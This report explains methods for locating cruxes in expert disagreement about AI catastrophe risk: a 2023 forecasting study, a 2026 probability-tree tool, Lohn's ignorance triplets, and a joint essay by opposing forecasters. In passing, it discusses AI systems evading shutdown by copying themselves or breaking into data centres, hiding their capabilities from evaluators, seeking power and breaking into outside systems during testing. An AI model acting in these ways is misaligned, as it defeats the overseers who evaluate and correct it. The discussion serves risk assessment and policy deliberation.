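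Here are the forecasts of two participants on the dangerous-capabilities question. The names are aliases.

| | Yael (worried) | Blake (sceptic) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Evaluators find the capabilities by 2030 | 31.5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe if they do | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Catastrophe if they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% |

Yael's VOI is 0.315 × 0.00664 + 0.685 × 0.00156 = 0.0032. For scale, the organisers compared it with the VOI of a question whose answer would tell Yael for certain whether the catastrophe happens. That maximum is 0.234, so Yael's VOI for this question is 1.35% of it. The VOI and the percentage both equal the worried group's medians. Blake's VOI is less than a millionth, or about 0.01% of Blake's maximum.

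For VOD, the disagreement between two people is the distance between their estimates, measured in both directions and added up:

D(p, q) = KL(p, q) + KL(q, p)

VOD = D now − [w × D if C + (1 − w) × D if no C]

Here w is a joint probability for C, found by multiplying the two people's odds of C, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability. Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5% give 22.2%. Their disagreement is 0.4928 now, and would be 0.6961 if evaluators found the capabilities and 0.4010 if they didn't. The average of the last two, weighted by w, is 0.4664, so the VOD is 0.0264, about 5% of the current disagreement. A negative VOD would mean that the pair should expect to disagree more.

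The organisers could form 121 pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant. Blake and Yael were the middle pair, so the headline result is that this crux would close about 5% of the gap between them. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that 5% to the gap of 22.7 percentage points and report a narrowing of 1.2 points. Averaging the gap itself over the crux's two possible answers gives a narrowing of 1.0 point.

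Even this small narrowing depends on whose forecast of the crux is right. It disappears if Yael's forecast of 31.5% replaces the joint 22.2%, because Yael's 22.9% estimate already averages over both answers to the crux and so, in Yael's view, is as likely to be too low as too high. With Blake's forecast of 15%, the narrowing is almost 10%, because Blake thinks Yael will probably get the reassuring answer.

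### Which questions mattered

The table gives group medians for some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so no row describes a single person.

| By 2030: | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no | Worried: chance of yes | Worried: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the dangerous capabilities | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
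| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Top superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction will almost certainly exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 40% | 25% / 25% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |
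| The US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 80% | 21% / 21% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would become more worried if superforecasters did, and the worried group would become less worried if alignment researchers did. They would probably be responding to new evidence rather than following the crowd, since evidence that changed the minds of people whose reasoning they trust would probably convince them too. But such a crux is of little use to a panel, since it doesn't specify what the evidence would be.

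The two groups' other top cruxes also differed. The worried group cared about a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, war between major powers, and the dangerous-capabilities question. The sceptics cared about lethal technology, because many of them thought killing everyone would be very hard. They also wanted to know whether AI would swing an election on its own initiative and whether a developer would have to shut down a system that had started seeking power. Answering one group's questions would therefore do little to persuade the other.

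The dangerous-capabilities question was expected to narrow disagreement the most, ranking first for 49 of the 121 pairs when its flash and in-depth versions are counted together. Most of that narrowing would come from the worried group becoming slightly less worried if evaluators found nothing, rather than from both groups moving towards each other. If evaluators did find the capabilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance. The sceptics' VOI was about 120 times as high when the organisers recalculated it with the worried group's forecasts of the crux, so if those forecasts are right, the sceptics should expect to change their estimates more than they do now.

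Six questions, including the last two in the table, had no value of information for the median person in either group. The groups were far apart on compulsory testing, at 10% and 80%, but neither answer would change the median estimate of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a public package of the study's data and code, includes a similar case. A sceptic called Eve gave AI-driven cyberattacks a 15% chance of meeting the question's conditions, and would put catastrophe at 3% whether or not they did.

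A question can also score low because of its wording. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. But the question was whether there would be four peer-reviewed demonstrations by 2030, and one worried participant wrote that this was "not very difficult to demonstrate".

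Some answers would increase disagreement. Riley, who was worried, put the risk at 30%, while Claire, a sceptic, put it at 0.0000001%. If the alignment researchers halve their estimates, Riley's estimate will drop to 15%. If they don't, which Riley and Claire both think more likely, Riley's will rise to about 34%. Claire's won't move in either case, so they should expect their disagreement to grow by about 10%.

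The oddest result concerned economic growth of more than 15% in a single year by 2070, to which the worried group gave a median probability of 43% and the sceptics 2%. Ten participants said such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. The worried group itself split six to five in favour of lower risk. Vincent thought AI useful enough to cause such growth would have a lot in common with AI that could end the world, and would raise the risk estimate to 60%. Stella pointed out that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so a yes would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems, and would lower the estimate to 1%. In Toulmin's terms, they accept the same datum but have opposite warrants, a disagreement that would stay hidden if experts were asked only whether such growth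 will happen.

### Four explanations for the gap

The organisers considered four explanations for the disagreement, one of which was that the two groups had never properly understood each other. At the end of the study, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists matched well. The worried group knew that the sceptics thought extinction required many things to go wrong and that the case for it was mostly theoretical. The sceptics could name fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to cut corners as reasons for worry. In one chapter, Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the explanation, but in their conclusion they call it "strong evidence". "Moderate" seems right, because the organisers judged the match themselves and some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them.

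The few changes of mind had little to do with argument. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave a reason from outside the study, the serious response to AI risk among politicians and the public that spring, when GPT-4 had just come out. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

The second explanation was that the groups disagreed about what would happen by 2030. They did, as the table shows, but no single question accounted for more than a small part of the gap. The sceptics had little room to expect a large rise in their own estimates, because someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%. Even after a quiet 2020s, there would also be 70 years left in which things could go wrong.

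The third explanation, different expectations about the long run, has more support. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But when asked for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to deploy powerful systems widely.

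The two groups nearly agreed about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Probability of at least one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

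The sceptics' first three figures sum to about 40% instead of 30% because they are medians, which don't have to add up. On these figures, much of the disagreement is about timing, but the groups also differed on how bad things would get this century. For example, the median probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12% in the worried group and 0.02% among the sceptics.

They seem to have differed less about how much risk is acceptable. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason why the policy response should differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. Koçak and colleagues found much the same with LeCun and Yampolskiy. This matters to a panel because members who hear "0.1%" may assume the expert wants nothing done.

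The last explanation was that the groups see the world differently, beyond their views on AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that theories rarely hold up in practice. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Both groups thought long chains of events were unlikely, but they applied this to different outcomes. Teshi, a worried participant, described the sceptics' reasoning as "default-success", because they multiply the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out. Teshi described their own as "default-failure", because it multiplies the probabilities of everything that must go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith's six premises follow the first pattern, and the choice of pattern can determine much of the answer before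 anyone assigns a probability.

This explanation fits what the participants wrote, but the organisers didn't test it. To do so, they would have needed the same people to debate another subject, which they list as future work.

### Weak points in the design

With 11 people in each group, one or two different recruits could have changed the results. The organisers checked this by drawing many new groups of 11 at random from the same participants, with repeats allowed, and ranking the questions again. For the worried group, the questions about economic growth and the alignment researchers' opinions stayed near the top. For the sceptics, the question about the superforecasters' opinions ranked above any given other question in about three-quarters of the draws. Much of the rest of the sceptics' ranking was noise, so a panel could use the leading questions but shouldn't rely on the order of the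 others.

Recruitment is a bigger problem. Open Philanthropy funded the study, suggested the first worried participants, and supplied an expert for a question session. Its researchers were also to judge whether AI had "caused" a catastrophe. The worried group may therefore reflect only one network's concerns about AI. Nine of the eleven sceptics were generalist forecasters, so the study can't separate scepticism about AI from the habits of professional forecasters. Sceptical AI researchers, such as LeCun, might have named quite different cruxes. Because the organisers chose people from the two ends of the debate, the study shows little about how someone with views in between would reason.

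The wording of the dangerous-capabilities question, the best crux in the study, was disputed, and two people could give it the same probability while imagining different events. "Avoiding being switched off" could mean starting spare copies on rented servers, or breaking into a secure computing centre and running there undetected, which is far harder. James, a sceptic, thought a model might have all three abilities in a "Yes, but only barely" form. Blake noted that the question was about what evaluators would conclude after putting a model under pressure, and would have given a much lower probability to a model doing these things unprompted. Ume, from the worried group, thought a dangerous system wouldn't be foolish enough to show evaluators what it could do, so a positive result would probably mean that the system was safe, and Ume's estimate would fall from 60% to 3%.

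The answers also changed with the time people spent on them. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The worried group's median estimate of catastrophe if this happened was 37% in the flash version but 17% in the in-depth version, where it was lower than their estimate if the disasters didn't happen. People also didn't always predict their own reactions well. The worried group mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered them during the study because politicians had started paying attention. A VOI score depends on the accuracy of such predictions, and there is little evidence that anyone makes them accurately.

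The cruxes are also correlated. If evaluators find the dangerous capabilities, it is also more likely that AI will write and deploy better AI without permission, which was another of the questions. Adding up the scores would therefore count the same evidence twice. But several surprises together might change people's minds much more than any one of them. The organisers never asked for forecasts that assumed two or more answers at once, so nobody knows how much of the gap all the questions could close together. A probability tree, which scores cruxes node by node, can represent such connections.

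### What has happened since

The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Its subtitle mentions only the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the 2024 subtitle mentioned its "potential and pitfalls". The journal version also has two new authors and omits one from 2024.

Some evidence on short-term accuracy is now available from the 2022 tournament. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, not all of them about AI. On one AI milestone, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had predicted 2035 and experts 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The 11 sceptics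 were among the tournament's 169 participants, but the organisers recruited the worried group separately, so this is only indirect evidence about the people in the 2023 study. It gives a panel no reason to prefer either camp's forecasts for 2100.

Most of the crux questions run until 2030. They can resolve yes early, but a no usually has to wait for the deadline, and no is the reassuring answer to the question about dangerous capabilities. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems during testing. These incidents bear on that question, but it resolves yes only if an evaluator concludes that leading models have all three abilities. The question of whether AI will solve one of a short list of famous mathematical problems could also resolve early. The median sceptic put the probability at 20%, and the median worried participant put it at 10%. A yes would hardly change the sceptics' estimates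 of AI risk and would leave the worried group's median estimate at 20%, slightly lower than after a no.

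## A probability tree that compares two people's assumptions

The 2023 study took eight weeks and needed organisers to calculate the scores. A web tool released in May 2026 lets any two people compare their assumptions about AI risk without help. It came out of AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme for team projects. The camp's announcement, *AI Safety Camp 11*, describes Sean Herrington's plan to map the assumptions behind disagreements about AI catastrophe and look for a minimal set required for human extinction. The tool that Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues introduced in *We made a map of the doom debate* is a tree in which users enter their own probabilities, and the software calculates their overall probability of catastrophe, often called P(doom). It doesn't contain the minimal set that Herrington planned to look for.

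### One formula, used four times

The team wanted a structure that people with opposite views could all accept, a requirement they called "worldview independence". Herrington cites LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction below 0.01%, and Yampolskiy, who puts it above 99.99%. The team decided that every part of the structure had to be a mathematical statement, because people that far apart agree on little else. They chose the formula that was used earlier to average over the two ways Jumps could turn out:

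P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

E is the event people fear will happen within a chosen period, such as 30 years. A is a set of possible worlds, for example those in which AI makes E more likely. The formula is true for any E and any A, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to a view about AI. Unlike Carlsmith's chain, it includes catastrophes that happen when a premise is false.

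The base tree uses the formula at four branching points.

| Worlds it divides | One branch | Other branch |
|---|---|---|
| All | AI makes catastrophe more likely. | AI makes no difference or reduces the risk, though a nuclear war or a pandemic could still be catastrophic. |
| AI-driven | One AI system adds more to the danger than all the others combined. | No system does. For example, AI systems fight each other or conspire together. |
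| Single AI | The system has an internal model of catastrophe: it understands which actions could lead to one. | It has no such model, like a simple missile detector that a nuclear power has trusted with retaliation. |
| Internal model | The system expects the catastrophe it causes. | It doesn't, for example because it makes a mistake. |

These splits produce five endpoints, so a user who fills in the whole tree enters nine probabilities, one for each of the four splits and one for the chance of catastrophe at each endpoint. Someone with no opinion about the lower branches can set a value higher up instead. Users can also change the event, such as to "a bioweapon gets deployed", and mark their figures as an inside view, based only on their own model of the problem, or an outside view, which allows for the model being wrong. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a forecaster gives an inside view of 42.22%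 and an all-things-considered figure of 17.42%. If one expert entered an inside view and another an all-things-considered figure, the tool could show a disagreement that didn't exist.

People can accept the formula and still disagree about what belongs in A. The team had "a bunch of debates" about the first split, and settled on whether AI raises or lowers the risk overall. Suppose AI greatly reduces the risk of nuclear war but adds a smaller risk of an AI takeover, and then the takeover happens. By that test, this world belongs on the "not AI-driven" side, because AI lowered the overall risk. But the second post in the team's series, which defines each node (box) on the tree, attributes all the danger on that side to other causes.

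The last split has a similar problem. One of the team's examples is an AI that knowingly accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe because it believes its decision will benefit humanity. This AI doesn't expect a catastrophe under the launch post's definition, since it thinks one probably won't happen. The same AI goes on the other branch under the second post's definition, by which an AI "expects" catastrophe if it knows its chosen action changes the probability of one. Two users could therefore agree about everything that might happen and still enter different numbers.

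### Swapping one assumption at a time

Here is an invented example that uses only the first split.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(A): AI makes catastrophe more likely | 80% | 50% |
| P(E \| A): catastrophe if it does | 30% | 6% |
| P(E \| not A): catastrophe if it doesn't | 2% | 2% |
| P(E): total | 24.4% | 4.0% |

The gap is 20.4 percentage points. To find the cruxes, the software replaces one person's value at a node with the other's and recalculates the total. It does this in both directions and shows the results as two bars beside each node.

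| Value swapped | Person 1's new total | Person 2's new total |
|---|---|---|
| P(E \| A) | 5.2% (down 19.2 points) | 16.0% (up 12.0 points) |
| P(A) | 16.0% (down 8.4 points) | 5.2% (up 1.2 points) |
| P(E \| not A) | 24.4% (no change) | 4.0% (no change) |

The scores depend on the direction of the swap because each person's other assumptions stay in place. The two people's values for P(E | A) are 24 points apart. Person 1 multiplies that difference by 0.8, their probability of an AI-driven world, and person 2 multiplies it by 0.5. The direction matters more for P(A). Person 1 thinks an AI-driven world is 28 points more dangerous than any other, while person 2 thinks it is only 4 points more dangerous, so P(A) is a crux for person 1 and barely one for person 2.

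The scores don't add up to the gap either. Person 1's sum to 27.6 points, which is 7.2 too many, and person 2's sum to 13.2, which is 7.2 too few. The 7.2 points come from the two assumptions differing at once (0.30 × 0.24 = 0.072), so neither assumption accounts for them alone. If person 1 adopts person 2's P(E | A) first, that change accounts for 19.2 points of the gap and P(A) for the remaining 1.2. If person 1 adopts P(A) first, it accounts for 8.4 points and P(E | A) for 12.0. Averaging the two orders gives 15.6 for P(E | A) and 4.8 for P(A), which add up to the gap. Because the split depends on the method, a panel should ask how a figure was calculated before accepting a claim that one crux "explains 94% of the disagreement".

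Agreeing about one node can even widen the gap. Suppose person 2 puts P(E | not A) at 10% instead of 2%, perhaps because they worry about nuclear war. Person 2's total is then 8.0%, which is 16.4 points below person 1's 24.4%. If person 1 adopts the 10% estimate, their total rises to 26.0% and the gap grows to 18.0 points. This happens when the person who is more pessimistic overall is more optimistic about that node. The tool marks it with a bar drawn to the left. Person 1 may still have learned something true, so a wider gap needn't mean that the conversation failed.

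The tool also has a sensitivity analysis, which needs only one person's figures. It calculates how fast the total changes as each value changes (the derivative of the total with respect to that value). For person 1 in the original example, a one-point rise in P(E | A) adds 0.8 points to the total, and a one-point rise in P(A) adds 0.28. A crux score is this sensitivity multiplied by the difference between the two people's values. Person 2's total has a sensitivity of 0.5 to both P(E | A) and P(E | not A), but P(E | not A) isn't a crux because the two people agree about it.

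Neither score measures the effect of changing the tree itself. Most of the recent rise in the total in *My P(doom) is 17.42%* came from such a change, when the forecaster stopped discounting the inside view too heavily.

Users who are unsure of a value can enter a range. Suppose person 1 enters 70% to 90% for P(A) and 20% to 40% for P(E | A), and keeps P(E | not A) at 2%. The "worst case" setting calculates the total once with the lowest values and once with the highest, which gives a range of 14.6% to 36.2%. The "independent" setting treats the ends of each range as 10th and 90th percentiles and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. A low draw for one value often coincides with a high draw for the other, so the resulting range is narrower, at about 16% to 33%.

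Herrington generally recommends the independent setting, but it assumes that a person who is too pessimistic about one value is no more likely to be too pessimistic about the next. Carlsmith's estimate varied with his mood, which suggests that people's answers tend to rise and fall together. If so, the independent setting makes people look surer of the total than they are. Another display shows how much the range would shrink if the user settled on one value. If person 1 settled on exactly 30% for P(E | A), their range would shrink to about 22–27%. Settling on 80% for P(A) would barely narrow it, leaving about 16–32%.

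### What readers found missing

Most of the disagreement in the example comes from P(E | A), but a panel learns little more from this than that the two people disagree about how dangerous AI is. The crux questions in the 2023 study were at least about events that could happen by 2030. The lower branches of this tree divide the dangerous worlds by the number of AI systems and the knowledge of the most dangerous one, and many people's estimates don't depend on either.

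One reader who commented on the launch post thought it was basically irrelevant whether a superintelligence has a model of catastrophe. This reader wanted questions about whether AI capability will take off slowly or quickly, whether today's alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will take the risk seriously. Another reader's main cruxes were the difficulty of alignment and the chance of a strong treaty that would ban dangerous AI development and give safety researchers more time.

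A node missing from the tree can hide the real crux. Suppose persons 1 and 2 both think that an AI-driven world has a 60% chance of catastrophe without a treaty and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no chance with one. Person 1 puts the probability of a treaty at 50%, and person 2 puts it at 90%. Their values for P(E | A) are then 30% and 6%, as in the example. They agree about how dangerous AI is with and without a treaty, and disagree only about whether governments will sign one. The tool would show a long bar at P(E | A), and the panel would probably conclude that the two people disagree about the technology.

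In reply to comments, an author explained that they made the internal-model split after realising that "AI" also covers old-fashioned systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue. The author thought a system that doesn't understand what it is doing poses a different kind of danger from one that does. To account for views on the speed of AI progress, the author suggested changing the timeframe. But the timeframe only sets a deadline for the catastrophe, and two people with the same deadline can still disagree about whether capability will jump. When a reader wanted specialised systems separated from misaligned superintelligence, the author conceded that parts of a shared structure would be "absolutely meaningless to some people and essential to others", so someone still has to choose which splits to make, even if the formula is neutral.

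The last split could matter to a panel even if it changes nobody's total, because giving an AI the right goals wouldn't prevent it from causing a catastrophe by mistake. While trying to divide up the possible worlds, the team noticed it had been assuming that a dangerous AI must want the catastrophe. Herrington compares that assumption to a chimpanzee reasoning that humans, who are smart enough to go to the moon, would never be dumb enough to cause climate change. The team now thinks it significantly more likely than before that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI could cause a catastrophe accidentally.

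The published tree has no node for human policy, but an earlier version had one. In *Are we locked into P(doom)*, a participant in the project describes that version, which had "Dangerous AI occurs" at the top. The branch on the AI system's capacity had about a dozen nodes, while the branch on the external environment had two, "conducive human policy" and "sustained capacity for development". The participant thought both were arguably certain already, which made probabilities for them almost meaningless, and wondered why the team was treating the environment as an afterthought.

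The participant went on to build a separate tool, which multiplies three probabilities:

- that the conditions people depend on can change for the worse
- that AI is powerful enough to change them
- that they will worsen faster than people can correct them

Policy affects the third probability, so a panel could use this tool to discuss how well governments might respond. But that probability doesn't measure the chance of an unrecoverable collapse, because for a few years conditions can worsen faster than people correct them, and then improve.

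The same essay makes the more general criticism that trees about AI risk are full of definitional claims that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to. This is fair for questions such as what counts as a goal. But the essay's own example, that sufficiently capable AI will develop instrumental goals (goals that are useful for achieving others), seems to be a causal claim, and people can look for evidence about it once they agree on the terms.

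The tool also comes with preset worldviews for prominent people. An AI system estimated these from their public statements, and Herrington warns that the people haven't endorsed them. A public statement rarely contains more than one overall estimate, and many combinations of the tree's nine probabilities would produce the same one. So the presets, like the probabilities that Meyer's program has to fill in, may contain judgements that the person never made. A panel would do better to ask its own experts to fill in the tree.

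Nobody has shown that the tool helps two people find their cruxes. The second post ends with a placeholder for a third, and neither published post contains data from users. The team members' account of what they learned about accidents is some evidence that building a tree is useful, but they had spent months on theirs, and a visitor who moves nine sliders may learn much less.

### Does one probability hide ignorance?

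The tool's reset button sets every value to 50%, which makes the total 50% as well. Someone who leaves a node at 50% because they know nothing about it gets the same result as someone who studied the question and found the evidence evenly balanced. A very wide range would distinguish the two cases, but the user has to know to enter one.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes recording ignorance directly. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You have evidence for a star on one side out of six, evidence against it on two, and no information about three. Lohn writes this as a triplet [C, N, I], for certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which here is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Three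 different quantities follow:

- Belief = C, the strength of the evidence for a star: 1/6, or 17%
- Plausibility = 1 − N, what remains after removing the evidence against it: 4/6, or 67%
- Probability = C / (C + N), an estimate from the sides you have seen: 1/3, or 33%

If you had seen all six sides, the three figures would be the same. The more ignorance there is, the further apart Belief and Plausibility can be. Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance, because nobody has a record of past cases to count. He applies this idea to the 2023 study's worried group, whose initial median of 25% could mean at least three things.

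| What the expert might mean | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know enough to judge, and the odds are one in four." | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% |
| "There is almost no evidence either way, and slightly more of it is against." | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| "I have some evidence for it and none against", with "probability" used loosely for Belief | [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% |

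The two groups could have the same Belief and still report very different probabilities. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the sceptics' 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the worried group's 25%. In that case, they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much anyone knows. Lohn doesn't think this happened, because the groups' written reasons suggest they also differed about the evidence for catastrophe.

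The second reading in the table depends heavily on Lohn's formula for probability, which leaves out I. Someone could just as reasonably divide the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into almost 50% instead of 25%. It isn't clear that an expert who felt that ignorant would say "25%".

Combining several experts' answers involves more choices, and these can change the result considerably. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and their combined Belief can be as low as 3% or as high as 32%. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other. The conflict is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29, and the part on which both expect catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20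 = 0.03. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, giving a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up what is left, giving 0.03 / 0.71 = 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility.

Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, but experts on AI risk have often read the same papers. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling when evidence overlaps in this way, because it works more like an average. He admits that having several rules with varied and sometimes paradoxical results is "an important shortcoming". He also warns that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises the more basic objection that forecasts of extinction from AI are far too unreliable to be useful. If so, Belief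 and Plausibility figures would probably be no better, since they come from the same experts.

A panel can use Lohn's idea without any of these rules. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence for the outcome is and, separately, how strong the evidence against it is. A panel should be careful with the word "plausibility", because members who hear that a catastrophe is "99.7% plausible" may think experts expect it, when the figure mostly reflects ignorance.

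The two questions would be most useful at the node with the longest crux bars. In the example, that is P(E | A), which person 1 puts at 30% and person 2 at 6%. If both say there is little evidence either way, their estimates are guesses and the panel shouldn't rely much on either. If person 2 says there is strong evidence against catastrophe, panel members can ask what that evidence is and whether person 1 has seen it.

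## Agreements written down jointly by opponents

Diagrams of a dispute leave out most of what the two sides agree on. Cottier and Shah dropped premises that seemed uncontroversial, and Herrington's tool gives a score of zero to a value that two people share. That makes sense for finding cruxes, but a panel also has to make recommendations. It may be able to decide what a government should require now without settling a dispute about the 2030s.

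In November 2025 the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. The two works named in its title are widely read and give opposed accounts of AI's future. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world radically within about a decade. They think progress will speed up sharply once AI systems automate AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual economic growth of the kind that followed electricity or the internet. They think organisations will be slow to adopt AI and adapt to it, so better models won't transform the economy quickly.

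The essay grew out of a workshop in July 2025 at the think tank where Lohn works. Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Carlini later wrote the first draft from conversations with both sides. The others rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views.

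### Eleven points

Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", which the joint essay uses for AI systems that learn, adapt and work autonomously at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper. The table sorts the essay's 11 points by type.

| Agreed point | Type | What the authors add or still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI will be a normal technology. | Forecast, resting on a causal claim | The *AI 2027* authors think it may stop being normal somewhat earlier. |
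| 2. Strong AGI built and deployed soon would not be normal. | Causal claim | Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a lab can build it by scaling up language models. |
| 3. AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests). | Forecast | They dispute how much the scores reveal about real work. |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade. | Forecast | The *AI 2027* authors expect the failures to end within 10 years, Kapoor and Narayanan much later. |
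| 5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet. | Forecast | They dispute how much bigger. |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved. | Factual claim, with a recommendation to fund research | They dispute whether other controls could contain superhuman AI. |
| 7. AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems. | Policy | The *AI 2027* authors might hand over some decisions later. |
| 8. Transparency, auditing and reporting are beneficial. | Policy | |
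| 9. Governments must build the capacity to follow the AI industry. | Policy | |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good. | Causal claim, with a value judgement | None of them wants AI in everything as fast as possible. |
| 11. A secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and governments should look out for one. | Causal claim, with a recommendation | They dispute whether one could happen. |

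Point 1 rests on the claim that automating part of a job leaves the rest as a bottleneck. Suppose AI makes 70% of the work in AI research ten times as fast and the other 30% no faster. Research then takes 37% of the original time, a speedup of 2.7 times. Even if AI did that 70% instantly, the speedup would be only 3.3 times. Strong AGI removes this limit because, by definition, it can do the remaining 30% as well. Point 2 therefore follows largely from the definition, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede little by agreeing to it.

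Some of the forecasts are very cautious. Under point 3, the authors think it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system will outscore the best humans on every benchmark cited in the technical reports for three leading models of 2025. Under point 4, none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A bolder forecast is that AI still won't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. This already looks doubtful, at least in mathematics.

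### What a panel could act on

Points 7, 8, 9 and 11 contain measures that a citizens' panel could recommend without deciding who is right about strong AGI:

- Keep current AI systems from having autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making.
- Require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors test systems during training and at the end of it.
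- Protect whistleblowers, and give outside safety researchers legal safe harbours.
- Build technical expertise within government.
- Get information about AI companies' latest capabilities and safety incidents to the public quickly, so that rapid progress can't stay secret.

The two camps can support the same measure for different reasons. *AI 2027* supports transparency so that outsiders can notice an intelligence explosion in time. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that one is coming but agree that transparency is useful even without one. A panel could ask experts why they support a measure as well as whether they do, because an expert who supports audits only as an early warning may want different audits from one who supports them as ordinary product safety.

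Opponents can agree most easily on measures that cost little. Suppose a rule would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. It would remove two percentage points of risk for an expert who puts the risk at 20%, and a hundredth of a point for one who puts it at 0.1%. The rule is worth 200 times as much to the first expert, so if it's expensive, the second will support it only for its other benefits. The joint essay doesn't cover what should happen when a system fails an audit, or whether governments should ever slow development down, so a panel that wanted to consider a slowdown would face the dispute again. Lifland and Larsen later co-wrote *How to pace the US frontier*, which AI Futures Project, the *AI 2027* authors' organisation, published in August 2026.

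### What would change their minds

The main dispute is about what happens when AI automates AI research. According to *AI 2027*, this automation will more likely than not happen and lead to superintelligence within a decade. Kapoor and Narayanan think that building strong AGI requires feedback from the real world, which limits the pace however good the software gets. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

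The two sides also interpret the same test results differently. *AI 2027* treats some research and programming benchmarks, such as RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close automated research is. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an AI system can solve software test problems at a superhuman level and still be unable to replace a software engineer.

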